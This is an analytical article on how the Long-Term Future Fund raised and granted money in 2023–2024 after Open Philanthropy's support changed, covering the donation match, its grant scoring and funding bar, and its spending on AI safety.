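# The Long-Term Future Fund in 2024: raising and granting money after Open Philanthropy's support

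## Replacing Open Philanthropy's money with individual donations

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled money from many donors, and a small group of managers chose what to support with it. It made mostly small grants, chiefly to individuals working on risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The fund started in 2017 and was one of four at EA Funds. The others covered animal welfare, global health, and the groups and services of the effective altruism movement. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the managers closed the fund in 2026, and EA Funds opened a Transformative AI Fund with a large overlap in scope.

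Effective altruism is the project of working out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and the movement around it. Some people in the movement are longtermists, who hold that a person's distance from us in time matters no more than distance in space, and that most of the people who will ever live are still to come. They therefore give great weight to existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund*, a profile of the fund on a website for backing charitable projects, gave donors this case along with several reasons to give elsewhere. One was that nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a project that does well today also improves the distant future.

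Caleb Parikh led EA Funds and in 2024 also served as the LTFF's interim chair. Linch Zhang, previously a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, handled public communications and had joined EA Funds full-time by spring 2024. Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, ran Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. Most of the other fund managers had day jobs in AI safety or were in graduate school. Asya Bergal, the chair until late 2023, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that they usually worked 3 to 10 hours a week. EA Funds offered them $60 an hour, but many worked unpaid. Much of this story took place in public on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Parikh posts as calebp and Zhang as Linch.

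The grants were often small by the standards of institutional philanthropy. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) highlights examples for donors, including $1,500 for Joshua Clymer to rent computer chips for a first technical experiment and $121,575 for Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety.

### The ties before August 2023

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025), was the largest funder of AI safety work. Its money came mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the LTFF's funding, or about $3 million of the $7.4 million donated that year. The LTFF paid out $12 million in the same year, well above its income.

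In late 2021 the LTFF received $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another institutional donor. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, the report on that December's grants, Bergal guessed that smaller donors would not be able to support the fund's grantmaking from then on. More institutional money followed. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2022) lists $7,783,000 over two years for the LTFF and its sister, the EA Infrastructure Fund, and its *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) lists a further $3,370,000 in May 2023 for regranting and running costs.

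EA Funds and Open Philanthropy also shared staff. Bergal became chair of the LTFF in February 2021, joined Open Philanthropy two months later, and held both positions for more than two years. Max Daniel also worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the Infrastructure Fund. Claire Zabel supervised both of them at Open Philanthropy. She met Parikh regularly to give advice and sat on the board of the British Effective Ventures charity, which legally housed EA Funds together with its American counterpart. Open Philanthropy also paid EA Funds' entire operating budget.

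Parikh described all of these links when he announced the separation on 2 August 2023 in *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023). He also described some limits to them: most of the LTFF's money had come from elsewhere, Open Philanthropy's grants carried few restrictions, and Open Philanthropy as an organisation saw little of what the funds did, although Bergal and Daniel saw a great deal.

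### What changed, and why

Both chairs would step down, Daniel immediately and Bergal in October. Parikh would meet with a different board member, who did not work at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy would match public donations for six months instead of making a fixed grant, adding $2 for every $1 given, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds.

Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the separation earlier in the year. Parikh said both sides became interested in it after the FTX Future Fund, another large source of grants, shut down when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Small projects then depended heavily on one funder. Parikh hoped that a second, visibly independent funder would make people readier to disagree with Open Philanthropy in public, and would let EA Funds back work that Open Philanthropy rated poorly. There was also an internal reason.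 Some fund managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight in grant decisions than either Parikh or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. Each organisation also wanted some protection from the other's mistakes.

Parikh expected that the change would require staff to spend far more time on fundraising. By Parikh's estimate, they had spent about a hundred times as long evaluating and ranking grants as raising money. Parikh also expected that the fund would turn away applications it thought promising and that new chairs would be hard to find.

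In a short statement for Open Philanthropy, Zabel wrote that the aim was to make the funds less dependent on Open Philanthropy's evaluation of them while giving them time to find other supporters. She said donors should not necessarily read the match as "a strong endorsement", especially in future. She based the match on Open Philanthropy's past experience that the funds had reasonable processes and had often supported valuable projects it had not come across itself.

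MichaelStJules, a commenter on the forum, suggested a less flattering explanation. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its bar for longtermist grants so far that about half of its earlier ones would no longer pass, and perhaps EA Funds wouldn't either. Open Philanthropy might also simply prefer to choose grants itself, so that it didn't have to trust someone else's judgement and got back some of Bergal's and Daniel's time. On this view, the match was a polite way to exit, like the large final grant with which Open Philanthropy had spun off its criminal justice programme.

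Parikh had argued in the same thread that the match, together with Open Philanthropy's record of large grants, was some evidence that it thought money did more good at EA Funds than in its alternative uses. That is hard to reconcile with Zabel's statement, in which she declined to say so and mentioned a wish to conserve support for "the projects that seem best to us". Her account is compatible with the commenter's, though, because Open Philanthropy could want the funds to be independent and still doubt that they were the best use of its own next dollar. The design of the match does suggest that it wanted them to be independent, since a funder interested only in leaving would have had little reason to restrict whose donations it matched. Open Philanthropy refused to match any funder giving the two funds more than $5 million a year in total, or more than about $20 million a year to the wider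 field, because Zabel feared that the funds would just become more dependent on existing major donors.

Open Philanthropy would match donations only while the funds kept operating much as they had before. This condition was somewhat at odds with the talk of independence. The funds were free to do something different, but Open Philanthropy would not match donations for it.

### The arithmetic of the match

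Parikh thought the LTFF could spend $1 million a month on projects above its funding bar, the quality an application must reach to get money. Based on recent gifts, Parikh expected the public to give about $120,000 a month. The match would triple that to $360,000, leaving a gap of $640,000. With the match, the public could close the gap by giving an extra $213,000 a month, or $1.27 million over six months.

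The calculation ignored the cap on Open Philanthropy's matching funds. Expected gifts of $720,000 plus the extra $1.27 million make $1.99 million, which would require $3.98 million at a two-for-one match. Open Philanthropy had promised at most $3.5 million, a limit the fund would reach once the public had given $1.75 million. If donors had given exactly what Parikh asked for, the LTFF would have ended about half a million dollars short.

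A fuller appeal four weeks later, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023), corrected this. It raised the six-month target to $6.2 million by adding $200,000 for operating costs, and asked the public for $2.7 million. Only the first $1.75 million of that would be matched, so the remaining $950,000 would have to come from unmatched donations.

| Six months, LTFF only | 2 August request | 29 August appeal |
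|---|---|---|
| Target | $6.0M | $6.2M |
| Public gifts expected anyway | $0.72M | $0.7M |
| Extra public gifts requested | $1.27M | $2.0M |
| Match available, after the ceiling | $3.5M | $3.5M |
| Total if donors gave what was asked | $5.49M | $6.2M |

The second appeal worked quickly. By 13 September the fund had received, or had very credible promises of, about $1.1 million, roughly nine months of gifts at the rate Parikh had expected. The match brought the total to $3.3 million, enough to spend about $550,000 a month. Zhang told donors that the fund was no longer very short of money for the period, though it could still use more. On 21 December Zhang announced that donors had filled the match, about six weeks before it was due to expire.

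The sister fund did less well. It shared the appeal and the matching terms, but had depended on Open Philanthropy for 84% of its funding in 2022. According to its own report, *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (2024), individual donors gave it about $1.2 million, of which Open Philanthropy matched about $1 million, so it collected around $2 million of a possible $3.5 million. The offer alone therefore does not explain the LTFF's result. The LTFF already had more supporters of its own, and Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to give, was another likely source of donors. Its *Effective Altruism Funds* reports that it evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on the fund for its recommendations.

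Relying on individual donors meant that one person's doubts could keep a large sum from the fund. A LessWrong user called sapphire wrote that they would have wired the fund $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they hadn't been worried that AI safety work really serves to advance AI capabilities. The sum was about a third of everything the LTFF had raised by mid-September. Several fund managers, who found the question difficult themselves, replied.

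### What a matched dollar was worth

Zhang cautioned a donor on Manifund against thinking that the two-for-one match tripled a gift. Open Philanthropy would not otherwise have given the matching money to the LTFF, but the money came out of Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget and would probably have gone to other projects with similar aims. Zabel had said the same in August.

The point is easy to put as a formula. Suppose that a dollar at the LTFF does one unit of good, and that a dollar left with Open Philanthropy's longtermist programme does *v* units. A $1 gift puts $3 into the fund and takes $2 from that programme, so the good it does is

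3 − 2*v*.

In the comments on the August appeal, Zhang calculated that a donor who thinks Open Philanthropy's dollar is 90% as good as the fund's gets 1.2 units of value from a matched dollar, only slightly more than the 1 unit from an unmatched dollar, while a donor who puts it at 10% gets 2.8. If the two are equally good, the match adds nothing, and if Open Philanthropy's dollar is more than one and a half times as good, the gift does net harm. The match was therefore most attractive to people who thought the LTFF was a much better grantmaker than Open Philanthropy, which is roughly the group Zabel said she wanted to amplify.

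Even so, it was probably better for those donors than the fixed grants had been. Zhang and Parikh pointed out that under the old arrangement, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give the fund a dollar less. In the worst case, the donor was in effect funding Open Philanthropy's other projects.

The formula leaves out a further discount. Donors filled the match with weeks to spare, so if a person who gave $1,000 in September had kept it, later donors would very likely have used up the $2,000 of matching money before the end of January. Most single gifts therefore probably affected when the fund claimed the matching money, not how much of it the fund received. Nobody could be sure of this in September, and a match could go unfilled, as the Infrastructure Fund's did.

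The other dispute was about timing. Asked how urgent the need was, Parikh guessed that $100 in late August was as useful to the fund as $140 three months later, or about $350 in six months, once the match had ended. Most of the $350 reflects the match, which turned $100 given in August into $300. TylerMaule, a commenter, pointed out that the $140 figure implied an interest rate of about 160% a year and doubted that any grantee would choose $10,000 now over $14,000 in three months. Many of the grants were stipends lasting six to twelve months, so the fund could perhaps have paid half at once and the rest after the December donations arrived. It could perhaps also have borrowed, say, $300,000 against the millions it expected by the end of the year.

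Daniel Eth, a guest fund manager, replied that the comparison was with other grants. Extra money would let the fund support more people rather than pay the same people more, and Parikh guessed that the best unfunded applications in August were 40% better value than those the fund would be choosing among later. One reason, which Habryka gave in the appeal itself, was that many participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were applying for money to continue what they had started there, and their applications were urgent and unusually good. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, or $430,000 before matching, was among the best opportunities of his time as a grantmaker, but he admitted to "a bunch of reservations" about the fund and was unsure of the value of anything beyond about $2 million.

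Eth's reply explains how a large premium could exist, but it does not show that one could last. Zhang recognized that a successful public appeal for urgent money removes the urgency, and two weeks later most of the urgency was gone. Parikh's figure may have been fair for the first few hundred thousand dollars, but a donor who relied on it in October would have been badly misled.

### How independent the fund was in 2024

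A filled match means the public gave $1.75 million and Open Philanthropy gave $3.5 million. Open Philanthropy, whose money the LTFF was trying to replace, thus provided two-thirds of the first $5.25 million. That is higher than its 40% share in 2022, although the amount it gave now depended on how much the public donated.

Some of this money was probably still paying for grants in 2024. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) lists two grants to EA Funds, totalling $5,026,513, that Open Philanthropy recommended in December 2023 for regranting by the two funds and for operating expenses. The entry does not mention the match, but the total is consistent with it. As of 21 December, the LTFF had earned its full $3.5 million and Zhang put the Infrastructure Fund's progress at $1.3 million, which leaves a little over $200,000 for expenses. In a later update, apparently from around the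 end of 2024, Zhang reported that the LTFF had disbursed all its matching funds.

The LTFF received no further match in 2024. Zhang and colleagues told donors that spring that the fund's budget, and therefore its funding bar, would depend more on individual gifts than before. They also hoped to find institutional money in the longer run, which would make the fund more stable and let it appeal to donors less often.

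The board kept closer ties to Open Philanthropy than the August announcement might have led donors to expect. Zabel resigned as a trustee of the British charity on 28 March 2024, but Eli Rose, another Open Philanthropy employee, had joined on 9 February. For nearly seven weeks the charity had two trustees from its largest funder, and after Zabel left, Rose was one of three trustees. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2024 disclosed that Zabel and Rose both had significant influence over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions about the charity's projects. Open Philanthropy gave the charity £14.4 million that year, nearly half of its income from grants and donations. Much of that money had nothing to do with the LTFF, since the charity also housed several larger organisations, and the trustees had delegated daily business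 to the people running each project. Parikh had promised only a different person to report to, not a board without Open Philanthropy staff. Ending the tie required leaving Effective Ventures. Its trustees decided in November 2023 to spin out every project, and EA Funds was still preparing to leave in 2024.

The rule about chairs was also narrow. It made it unlikely that anyone would again chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy, but Eth noted that Open Philanthropy employees could still serve as ordinary fund managers. The Manifund profile, written while Parikh was filling in as chair, still listed Open Philanthropy grantmakers among the team's advisors. Much of that profile looks carried over from earlier years, so it is weak evidence about who was advising the team in 2024.

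Until the separation, Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' running costs, so every dollar the public gave went to grantees. This was its firmest remaining tie to the funds and the one least visible to donors. The costs were about $700,000 a year in 2023, and Zhang expected them to be about $800,000 in future. Between 60% and 80% went to Effective Ventures for paying out grants, legal work and technology, and the rest covered Parikh's salary of about $100,000, grantmakers' hours and contractors. Zhang and Parikh proposed that LTFF donors cover $400,000 a year of these costs, which would have reduced the share reaching grantees to between 94% and 97%.

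Open Philanthropy nevertheless continued to fund EA Funds' operating costs. Its *EA Funds Operating Expenses 2025* (2025) lists two grants totalling $602,000, mainly for the salaries of staff who work on operations and grant logistics, and Good Ventures' *EA Funds* (2025) dates the award to January 2025. Based on the 2023 estimates, the grants would cover at least three-quarters of a year's running costs for all four funds.

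## Choosing which applications to fund

Anyone could apply to the LTFF at any time, and the managers did little to seek out projects themselves, so what they could fund depended on who had heard of the fund. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023) collected the managers' answers to questions from the public. There, one manager estimated from a quick look at about 200 applications that 50–60% of applicants had found the fund through the effective altruism community and another 10–15% through programmes such as SERI MATS.

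### From application to vote

Each application went to a principal investigator, the fund manager responsible for assessing its benefits, drawbacks and cost. The investigator scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add scores of their own. The fund approved the grant if the average was above the funding bar, which stood at 2.9 when Zhang and Parikh described the system in August 2023 in the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*

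The scores are less informative than they look. Zero was supposed to mean that a grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score that it would do harm. But one manager gave low positive scores to projects that seemed slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote the objection. Another gave such projects negative scores and offered to withdraw the scores. Managers mainly wanted to know whether an application would clear the bar, so they scored carefully only near it. They seldom estimated cost-effectiveness explicitly. In a reply to a reader of its April 2023 report, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) guessed that they did so for 5–20% of grants.

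Applications often had only a few ratings to average. One manager said in September 2023 that a single person evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then checked the result. Another said two or three people usually rated each application. These accounts don't quite match, but a third manager explained that more people gave their views when an application was near the funding threshold or a mistake would have serious consequences.

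When managers disagreed, they leaned towards funding a project if one of them was very excited and the others were roughly neutral. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explained this by "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts many disappointments in return for a few very large successes. If a few projects produce most of the good, one person's excitement may be a better sign of a hit than everybody's mild approval. *Our grantmaking process*, from the ARM Fund, a sister fund with the same team, compares the approach to venture capital and adds that funders can learn from an unusual grant whether a new kind of work is worth supporting.

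Averaging the scores limits how much one enthusiastic manager can help an application, and this limit tightened as money became scarcer and the bar rose. Suppose three managers score an application and one gives it the maximum of +5. With a bar of 2.0, the other two need to average only a little over 0.5. With a bar of 2.5 they need 1.25, and at 2.9 they need 1.85, which is well above neutral.

One risk is that the most excited manager is simply the one who has overestimated the project most. Another is that a bad grant can do more damage than a bad investment. Commenters on Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023) debated this second risk. One, from Manifund, likened longtermist funding to backing very young companies, where a single huge success makes up for 99 failures. Another objected that an investor can lose only the money, while a grantmaker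 might fund outreach so combative that it sets the cause back. In a further reply, a commenter compared two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. If one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and 95 are worth about nothing, funding them all gains 600. If two are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each and the rest are worth about nothing, funding them all loses 1,000, so careful screening matters a great deal. The commenter thought the first case was closer to the truth, but based this only on intuition.

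In this period, Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a nonprofit that maintains websites and other shared services for people interested in AI safety, received $99,330, including $66,000 for a year of stipends for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time workers. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers who examined it in detail were not convinced that it met the fund's bar. AED was involved in about 15 projects, and some managers thought this was too many for it to do well. They also worried that mediocre websites would give newcomers a worse impression of the field. Habryka wasn't especially keen on any single project, but had heard from many people whom AED had helped in ways that are hard to document, such as moderating an online community for followers of Robert Miles's videos.

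The managers voted, and the grant passed. However, two sceptics who have studied a proposal are not quite the neutral bystanders the policy describes. The argument for AED was also that many small, diffuse benefits add up, rather than that it might be a spectacular success. That may be right, but it is a different argument from the one Zhang and colleagues gave for trusting a single enthusiast.

### How the bar followed the money

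The LTFF smoothed its spending over months but generally didn't save from one year to the next. The managers raised the bar for funding or referred applicants elsewhere when donations fell, and lowered the bar and looked for more applications when donations rose. Zhang and Parikh said the fund didn't save because its managers were not experts on when longtermist money does the most good, it could not invest its reserves as aggressively as a donor could, and donors had complained about unspent money.

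Before November 2022 the bar was 2.0. It rose to 2.5 when the money available to longtermist projects shrank, while the number of applications was growing. Bergal (2023) reported an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. Shortages at the LTFF itself then pushed the bar up several more times. It reached 2.9 in August 2023 and peaked around September. The managers lowered it after donors had filled the match, and by spring 2024 it had returned to roughly its early 2023 level, which would be about 2.5. Zhang expected it to stay fairly steady for some months.

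To show donors what these numbers meant, Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. This showed the lowest score the fund could afford to support at each budget. Parikh and Zhang then picked applications at random from each tier, and Zhang altered and combined them into fictional examples.

| Budget for six months | Funding bar | A fictional grant the fund could add at this level |
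|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Far above 2.9 | A year for a highly recommended computer science PhD to study how advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Translation of a blog series on existential risk and this century into Spanish ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD whom funders had already paid to learn AI safety, without substantial results ($85,000) |
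| $10 million | Lower than ever before | Travel to present a paper that the managers themselves didn't think especially useful ($2,000) |

In August 2023 the fund's reserves and firm promises put it at about the $1 million level. Applicants lower in the table have weaker records, and any reduction in risk would follow less directly from their grants. In Zhang's example of a typical case near the bar, a recent graduate of a leading university, with some signs of ability and commitment but nothing exceptional, asks for a stipend to do research that excites a mentor but not the fund managers. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would fall a little short of 2.5 and just clear 2.0.

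The tiers describe the fund's judgement better than a list of its best successes would, but they are rough. The examples include little about the applicants, whose quality and suitability strongly affected real decisions. A commenter also pointed out that drawing applications without regard to size can give a misleading picture of where the money goes, since the middle 90% of the fund's grants ranged from about $2,000 to $169,000. The commenter argued that larger grants should have had a greater chance of selection because donors care about the good done per dollar, and one of the managers agreed.

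A funding bar that moves with the fund's income is hard on applicants. The same proposal could succeed in October 2022 and fail a year later only because the fund had less money. The changing bar also slowed decisions. In September 2023, the median wait was about a month and the average about two. Zhang attributed part of the delay to managers holding applications that cleared the old bar but not the new one, in the hope of more donations.

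The shortage of money also narrowed the fund's focus. When it was most severe, according to one manager, nobody objected to reserving nearly all the remaining money for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The managers seem to have interpreted this loosely. Of the eight grants that Zhang and colleagues dated to September 2023 in their main table, seven were for work on AI, but four of those concerned governance or policy. The eighth was $5,000 for a blog's readers to hold meetups in Atlanta. Some of these decisions may have been made before the shortage began.

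### The grants near the bar in late 2024

In November 2023 Parikh and Zhang published a second list, of hypothetical grants that the fund had narrowly rejected. Unlike the August tiers, it covered a single level of quality, because by then they had a better idea of how much they could spend. The bar later fell, so in 2024 Zhang and colleagues told donors to read the list as grants the fund would now narrowly accept.

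On 29 November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which describes fictionalised versions of nine applications that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months.

| Project | Amount | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing parts of a language model with readable programs, at weekends | $6,000 | AI |
| Finishing a book on international law and catastrophic AI risk | $25,000 | AI |
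| Studying how coalitions form in AI governance | $40,000 | AI |
| A year of doctoral research on the security of new biotechnologies | $40,000 | Biosecurity |
| Recruiting and training people for AI safety in Southeast Asia | $50,000 | AI |
| Testing whether models can tell when they are, and use this to deceive | $60,000 | AI |
| A test of how far language models pursue goals | $65,000 | AI |
| Standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA | $105,000 | Biosecurity |
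| Three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems behave | $175,000 | AI |

Seven of the nine applications concern AI and make up $421,000 of the $566,000 total, or 74%. The other two concern biosecurity and total $145,000. These shares do not predict how the fund would divide an extra donation, because one doctorate makes up almost a third of the total, and the fund did not explain how it chose these nine from all the applications near the bar. Without the doctorate, AI's share falls to 63%.

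The list is more useful as a guide to costs and to the kind of people who apply. A donor could see that $50,000 might pay for a year of community-building or less than a year of one researcher's time, and that many borderline applicants had already published research or advised governments. But the 2024 descriptions consist almost entirely of strengths, so readers have to guess why the applications were borderline. The August 2023 examples had also mentioned weaknesses, including a previous grant with little to show for it and a paper the managers did not rate highly.

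A commenter complained that the post did not identify which cases had passed. The post was also inconsistent, describing the grants as "narrowly rejected or accepted" at the start and "at or just below" the threshold at the end. Donors can largely decide whether to give without knowing the verdicts, because an extra donation pays for projects close to the threshold, and those just above it should be worth about as much as those just below. But the verdicts would have helped donors judge the managers. Someone who would rather fund the DNA standards than the AI doctorate, for example, would want to know whether the fund had done the opposite.

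The same commenter asked whether applicants could have passed by asking for 10–25% less. The post does not answer this, although managers had said a year earlier that they made smaller counter-offers fairly regularly. Many applicants had other options, so even a 20% cut could make a grant unattractive.

### Judging work the fund already knew

The $121,575 grant to Robert Miles was a renewal, so the managers could judge him on his earlier work. The LTFF was his first significant funder, at a time when, according to the ARM Fund, others doubted the value of explaining AI safety to the public. By 2024 his videos typically drew 100,000 to 200,000 views, more than almost any other technical outreach on the subject, and many researchers liked how he presented their ideas. The grant included a $71,000 stipend, well below what he could have earned elsewhere, and most of the rest was for contractors.

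He had made few videos lately, going about a year without a new one before releasing a long video that partly explained why. Zhang and colleagues thought his other work, including a large question-and-answer site and private advice to researchers, was probably less valuable than the channel. The principal investigator believed even this work was significantly better than the fund's marginal grants. The renewal depended heavily on that judgement, because in a year with few videos the other work was most of what the grant paid for, and much of the evidence for its value was private.

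The managers found Logan Smith's research harder to assess. The fund had paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, about $160,000 in all. Smith worked on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network is doing by studying its internal workings. Smith's team used sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that re-express the tangled activity inside a language model as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often match a single feature to a particular concept. The fund also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the team's paper.

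The AI company Anthropic published similar research that attracted much more attention. Zhang counted the independent work and Anthropic's together among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior technical AI safety researcher who had read a draft strongly disagreed with this description. The researcher argued that the two papers had come out at about the same time, but only Anthropic's contained enough evidence to persuade others to build on the method. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted lacking the expertise to settle it. When a commenter asked about a conflict of interest, Zhang replied that the researcher did not work at Anthropic.

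If the critic is right, most of the field would probably have taken up sparse autoencoders at about the same time without the LTFF's money. The grants might still have been worthwhile because they trained people. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in this area, though donors who distrust AI companies might not consider that a benefit.

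By June 2024 the fund's managers had raised their bar for mechanistic interpretability grants because other funders and employers were now paying for this research, which meant another dollar from the LTFF would add less. They also hoped to encourage work on other approaches. Zhang called the change mild to moderate, and the fund continued to make such grants. Longterm Wiki's *4-months stipend to apply mechanistic interpretability to a real-world application, hallucinations* lists $60,000 for two researchers in July 2024.

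### Rejected projects and harmful ones

Zhang warned donors about adverse selection if they looked for projects themselves instead of paying the LTFF to do it. Other funders have often already rejected the projects that are still seeking money, sometimes for good reasons that they can't share. In one of Zhang's anonymised examples, an academic presented a research idea as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was a common line of inquiry. In other cases, the managers found credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Some private donors had funded projects because they were confident that the LTFF would fund them anyway, but it had already rejected several of those projects.

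These examples come from a fund that benefits if donors defer to it, but Zhang included one that doesn't support deferring. While Zhang was investigating some minor concerns about an applicant, another funder went ahead, apparently without making the same checks, and none of the concerns materialised. Most rejections happened because the managers didn't think the likely results justified the cost, not because of misconduct. The most common reason in Zhang's list was that an earlier grant had produced mediocre work.

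Secrecy protects applicants, but it also makes the fund's mistakes hard to find. When the LTFF wrongly rejected someone, often nobody else was in a position to notice, because few applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field. In September 2023 an Open Philanthropy grantmaker estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had done so.

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. The fund gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn their research on activation addition into academic papers. Activation addition steers a language model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. Better steering could make models safer, but also more profitable, which could speed up the development of stronger ones. Zhang guessed that the fund had made the right decision, and wrote that the managers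 often found such cases difficult and were still working out how to decide them.

The LessWrong user who withheld up to $400,000 over this worry had suggested that other donors might want reassurance. Zhang and colleagues later told donors that the managers who replied could give no strong assurance that their grants did no net harm. Zhang thought these managers were more pessimistic than the fund's typical manager. One of them doubted that any action aimed at the distant future could have much more than a 60% or 70% chance of turning out to be good. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who worked at ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued for funding people anyway. Chan thought that without grants for independent work, more people would take jobs at the AI companies, some on teams that make models more capable.

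The fund did promise never to support a project that its managers expected to do more harm than good. This is compatible with their admission, because a grant can be good on average and still turn out badly. If 100 grants each had a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, and their outcomes were independent, the chance of the whole portfolio doing net harm would be under 2%. If they all depended on one shared assumption, such as that alignment research helps more than it hastens dangerous AI, the chance would be 40%. The LTFF's portfolio was somewhere in between, and probably not close to independent, since so many of its grants relied on similar views about AI. The scoring system did little to prevent harmful grants, because a manager who gave a slightly harmful-looking project a low positive score, out of deference to more confident colleagues, made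 it easier for one enthusiast to get it funded.

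## Accounting for the grants and the share that went to AI safety

The fund accounted for its grants in payout reports, which list what it granted over a period and describe a few grants at length. The report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues covers the eleven months from 1 May 2023 to 31 March 2024, so it is mostly about the shortage and the match, and only three of its months fall in 2024. The managers accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3%. Excluding the 153 they rejected without a full evaluation, the acceptance rate was 23.7%. Applications averaged 75 a month, down from the 90 Bergal had reported for early 2023.

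The managers recommended $6,290,550, and the fund paid out $5,363,105 in 141 grants, an average of about $38,000 each. Zhang and colleagues did not explain the gap of $927,445. Some accepted grants were probably still awaiting payment, and others may have fallen through.

The payments averaged about $488,000 a month over eleven months. That is roughly half the $1 million a month Parikh had wanted to spend, and roughly half the pace of 2022, when the fund paid out about $12 million.

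Even $488,000 is probably a little too high. The main table includes eleven grants, worth $501,857, dated April 2024, after the period ended. They seem to be part of the total, because the table's 122 grants, six that appear only in the longer write-ups, and 13 that the fund left out at the grantees' request add up to exactly 141. This counts Logan Smith's $40,000 grant, which appears in both places, once. The managers had presumably approved the April grants by the end of March. Over twelve months, the average falls to about $447,000.

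### How much the fund granted in 2024

The fund seems to have published no payout report for the rest of 2024, so there is no firm total for the calendar year. The dated grants give a minimum of 30 grants worth $1,724,342 from January to March, and 41 worth $2,226,199 by the end of April. They also allow a comparison of three four-month periods.

| Award date | Grants | Total | Mean | Median | Share clearly for AI |
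|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–August 2023 | 40 | $1.25M | $31,200 | $17,600 | 92% |
| September–December 2023 | 41 | $1.15M | $28,100 | $25,900 | 94% |
| January–April 2024 | 41 | $2.23M | $54,300 | $34,100 | 80% |

Spending almost doubled after donors had given enough to claim the full match, but the number of grants stayed the same. Three large grants made up a third of the spending in early 2024: $275,000 to an anonymous grantee for an interpretability research platform, $272,800 to Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships for newcomers to AI safety, and $200,000 for a year of John Wentworth's alignment research. Without them, the mean grant would still have been about $39,000, higher than in either earlier period.

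Eth's prediction that extra money would support more people rather than higher pay was only partly right. Grants to organisations such as Apart can each support several people, so the number of grants understates how many people benefited. But a $100,000 grant in April 2024 was for raising pay at Timaeus, a research group whose work the fund wanted to continue. That may have been a good use of the money, since a group that pays badly can lose staff.

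The table leaves out 19 grants with no award date, worth about $850,000 in total. Even if all of them had been made in 2023, the fund would have granted about $407,000 a month from May to December of that year, well below the $557,000 a month it granted in early 2024.

An outside estimate of AI safety funding, updated in January 2025, put the LTFF's 2024 grants at $5.4 million, including $4 million for AI safety. The total is suspiciously close to the $5.36 million in the payout report by Zhang and colleagues. EA Funds' website lists that report under a single payout date, 1 April 2024, so anyone who sorted the fund's payouts by date would have counted all eleven months of grants as 2024 grants. The original title of the forum version also led one reader to think the report covered only March 2024, and the team changed it.

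If that is how the estimate arose, it mostly describes 2023, though it could still be roughly right by chance. The fund had granted $2.2 million by the end of April, so it needed to grant just under $400,000 a month to reach $5.4 million, which it could easily have done. At its January to April pace, it would have granted $6.7 million over the year, and according to an earlier version of the estimate, it planned to grant $8.4 million. A total between $5 million and $7 million therefore seems plausible, but this extrapolates from only four months.

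### What counts as AI safety

The same outside estimate put AI safety at about two-thirds of the LTFF's grants in 2023, and its figures for 2024 imply 74%. Both shares depend heavily on what counts as AI safety. The 128 grants in the payout report, sorted by their published descriptions, divide as follows.

| Purpose | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research, and training for it | 83 | $3,356,785 | 68% |
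| AI safety outreach, teaching, events and support for the field | 10 | $788,979 | 16% |
| AI governance and strategy | 10 | $180,531 | 4% |
| Other subjects | 18 | $515,412 | 10% |
| Unclear | 7 | $107,785 | 2% |

AI safety received 68% of the money if it is defined narrowly as technical research and individuals preparing for it, which is close to the outside estimate for 2023. Adding governance, Robert Miles's videos, Apart's fellowships and similar work brings the share to 87%. The broader figure is more useful to a donor who wants to know how much of a gift would go towards reducing risks from AI. Even if none of the $529,819 in unreported grants was for AI, the broader share would still be 79%.

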